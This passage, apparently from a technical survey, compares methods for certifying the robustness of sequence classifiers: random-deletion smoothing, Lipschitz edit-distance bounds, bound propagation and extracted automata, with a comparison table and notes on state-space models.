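For the typical file, the radius depended almost entirely on how much the classifier deleted. Without deletion, the network's accuracy was 98.9%. On another set of files, accuracy was also 98.9% without deletion but fell to 86.9% with 99% deletion, so deletion can reduce accuracy much more than the table shows.

The classifier estimates $\mu$ from a sample of random deletions, so the certificate holds with a stated probability and can fail only if that sample gives a misleading estimate. The certificate covers every string within the radius, unlike the statistical guarantee from a learned automaton.

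The method only needs the network's outputs, so the proof applies to recurrent networks too, although the experiments used a convolutional one. But the certificate covers the new classifier, not the original network. Randomised smoothing also tends to work badly with networks trained in the usual way, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs on strings with deleted symbols.

Random deletion suits large files much better than it suits strings from the Tomita grammars. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte file remain, which may be enough to recognise malicious software, but only one symbol of a 200-symbol string remains on average. Deleting even one symbol can destroy the relevant pattern. It always takes a string in grammar 5 out of the language, and deleting the 1 from 0010 leaves 000, which grammar 4 rejects.

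A certificate can also be too large, because it may cover strings whose correct label is different. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. In grammar 4, three edits are always enough to change the label of an accepted string of three or more symbols, so a correct classifier can have a certified radius of at most 2 for such strings.

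*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one edit can change the network's scores (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance). If one edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most $K$, then $r$ edits can reduce it by at most $rK$, and the answer can't change while $rK$ is less than the lead. If $K = 0.3$ and the lead is 1, the certified radius is 3 edits. This guarantee isn't statistical, and once $K$ is known, calculating the radius for a new text takes very little computation. The method is for convolutional text classifiers and doesn't cover recurrent networks.

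### Direct certificates and extraction compared

The table compares the two main direct approaches with an automaton extracted as a surrogate.

| | Bound propagation | Random deletion | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | sound for the network | covers the whole neighbourhood with a stated probability, but only for the new classifier | sound for the automaton; for the network, only with a proof that they agree |
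| String length | one fixed length per certificate | any length, but short strings lose too much | every length |
| Kind of change | small numerical changes, or a set of replacement words | insertions, deletions and substitutions | any change that an automaton can describe |
| Access | the network's weights | the network's answers, usually after special training | the network's answers for L*, hidden states for clustering |
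| Cost | seconds to minutes per input for small networks | around 1,000 runs per input | one extraction, then a short calculation per string |

Bound propagation offers the strongest guarantee for an existing network, but only for short sequences and small changes. An automaton takes less computation for checking many strings, because the analyst extracts it only once.

Bound propagation can supply the bounds on a single update that the proof by regions requires. It doesn't have to unroll the network to do this, so its errors don't build up over many steps. The analyst still has to find suitable regions.

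### Newer recurrent networks

Work on verifying recurrent networks still concentrates on older designs. In 2026, Lin and Hong tested Elman networks and small LSTMs. They left GRUs and classifiers that process a continuous stream for future work, although POPQORN already has bounds for GRUs. Streams are especially hard for certificates that cover inputs of a fixed length.

Neither Lin and Hong nor Lin and colleagues report tests on state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks. In the simplest of these, each layer updates its hidden state by a linear function, which bound propagation can handle exactly, so only the nonlinear functions between layers need approximation. In other state-space models, the input also determines how much of the old state to keep, so the update multiplies two uncertain values, as in an LSTM. Random deletion needs only a network's outputs, so it could certify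 a smoothed version of either kind.
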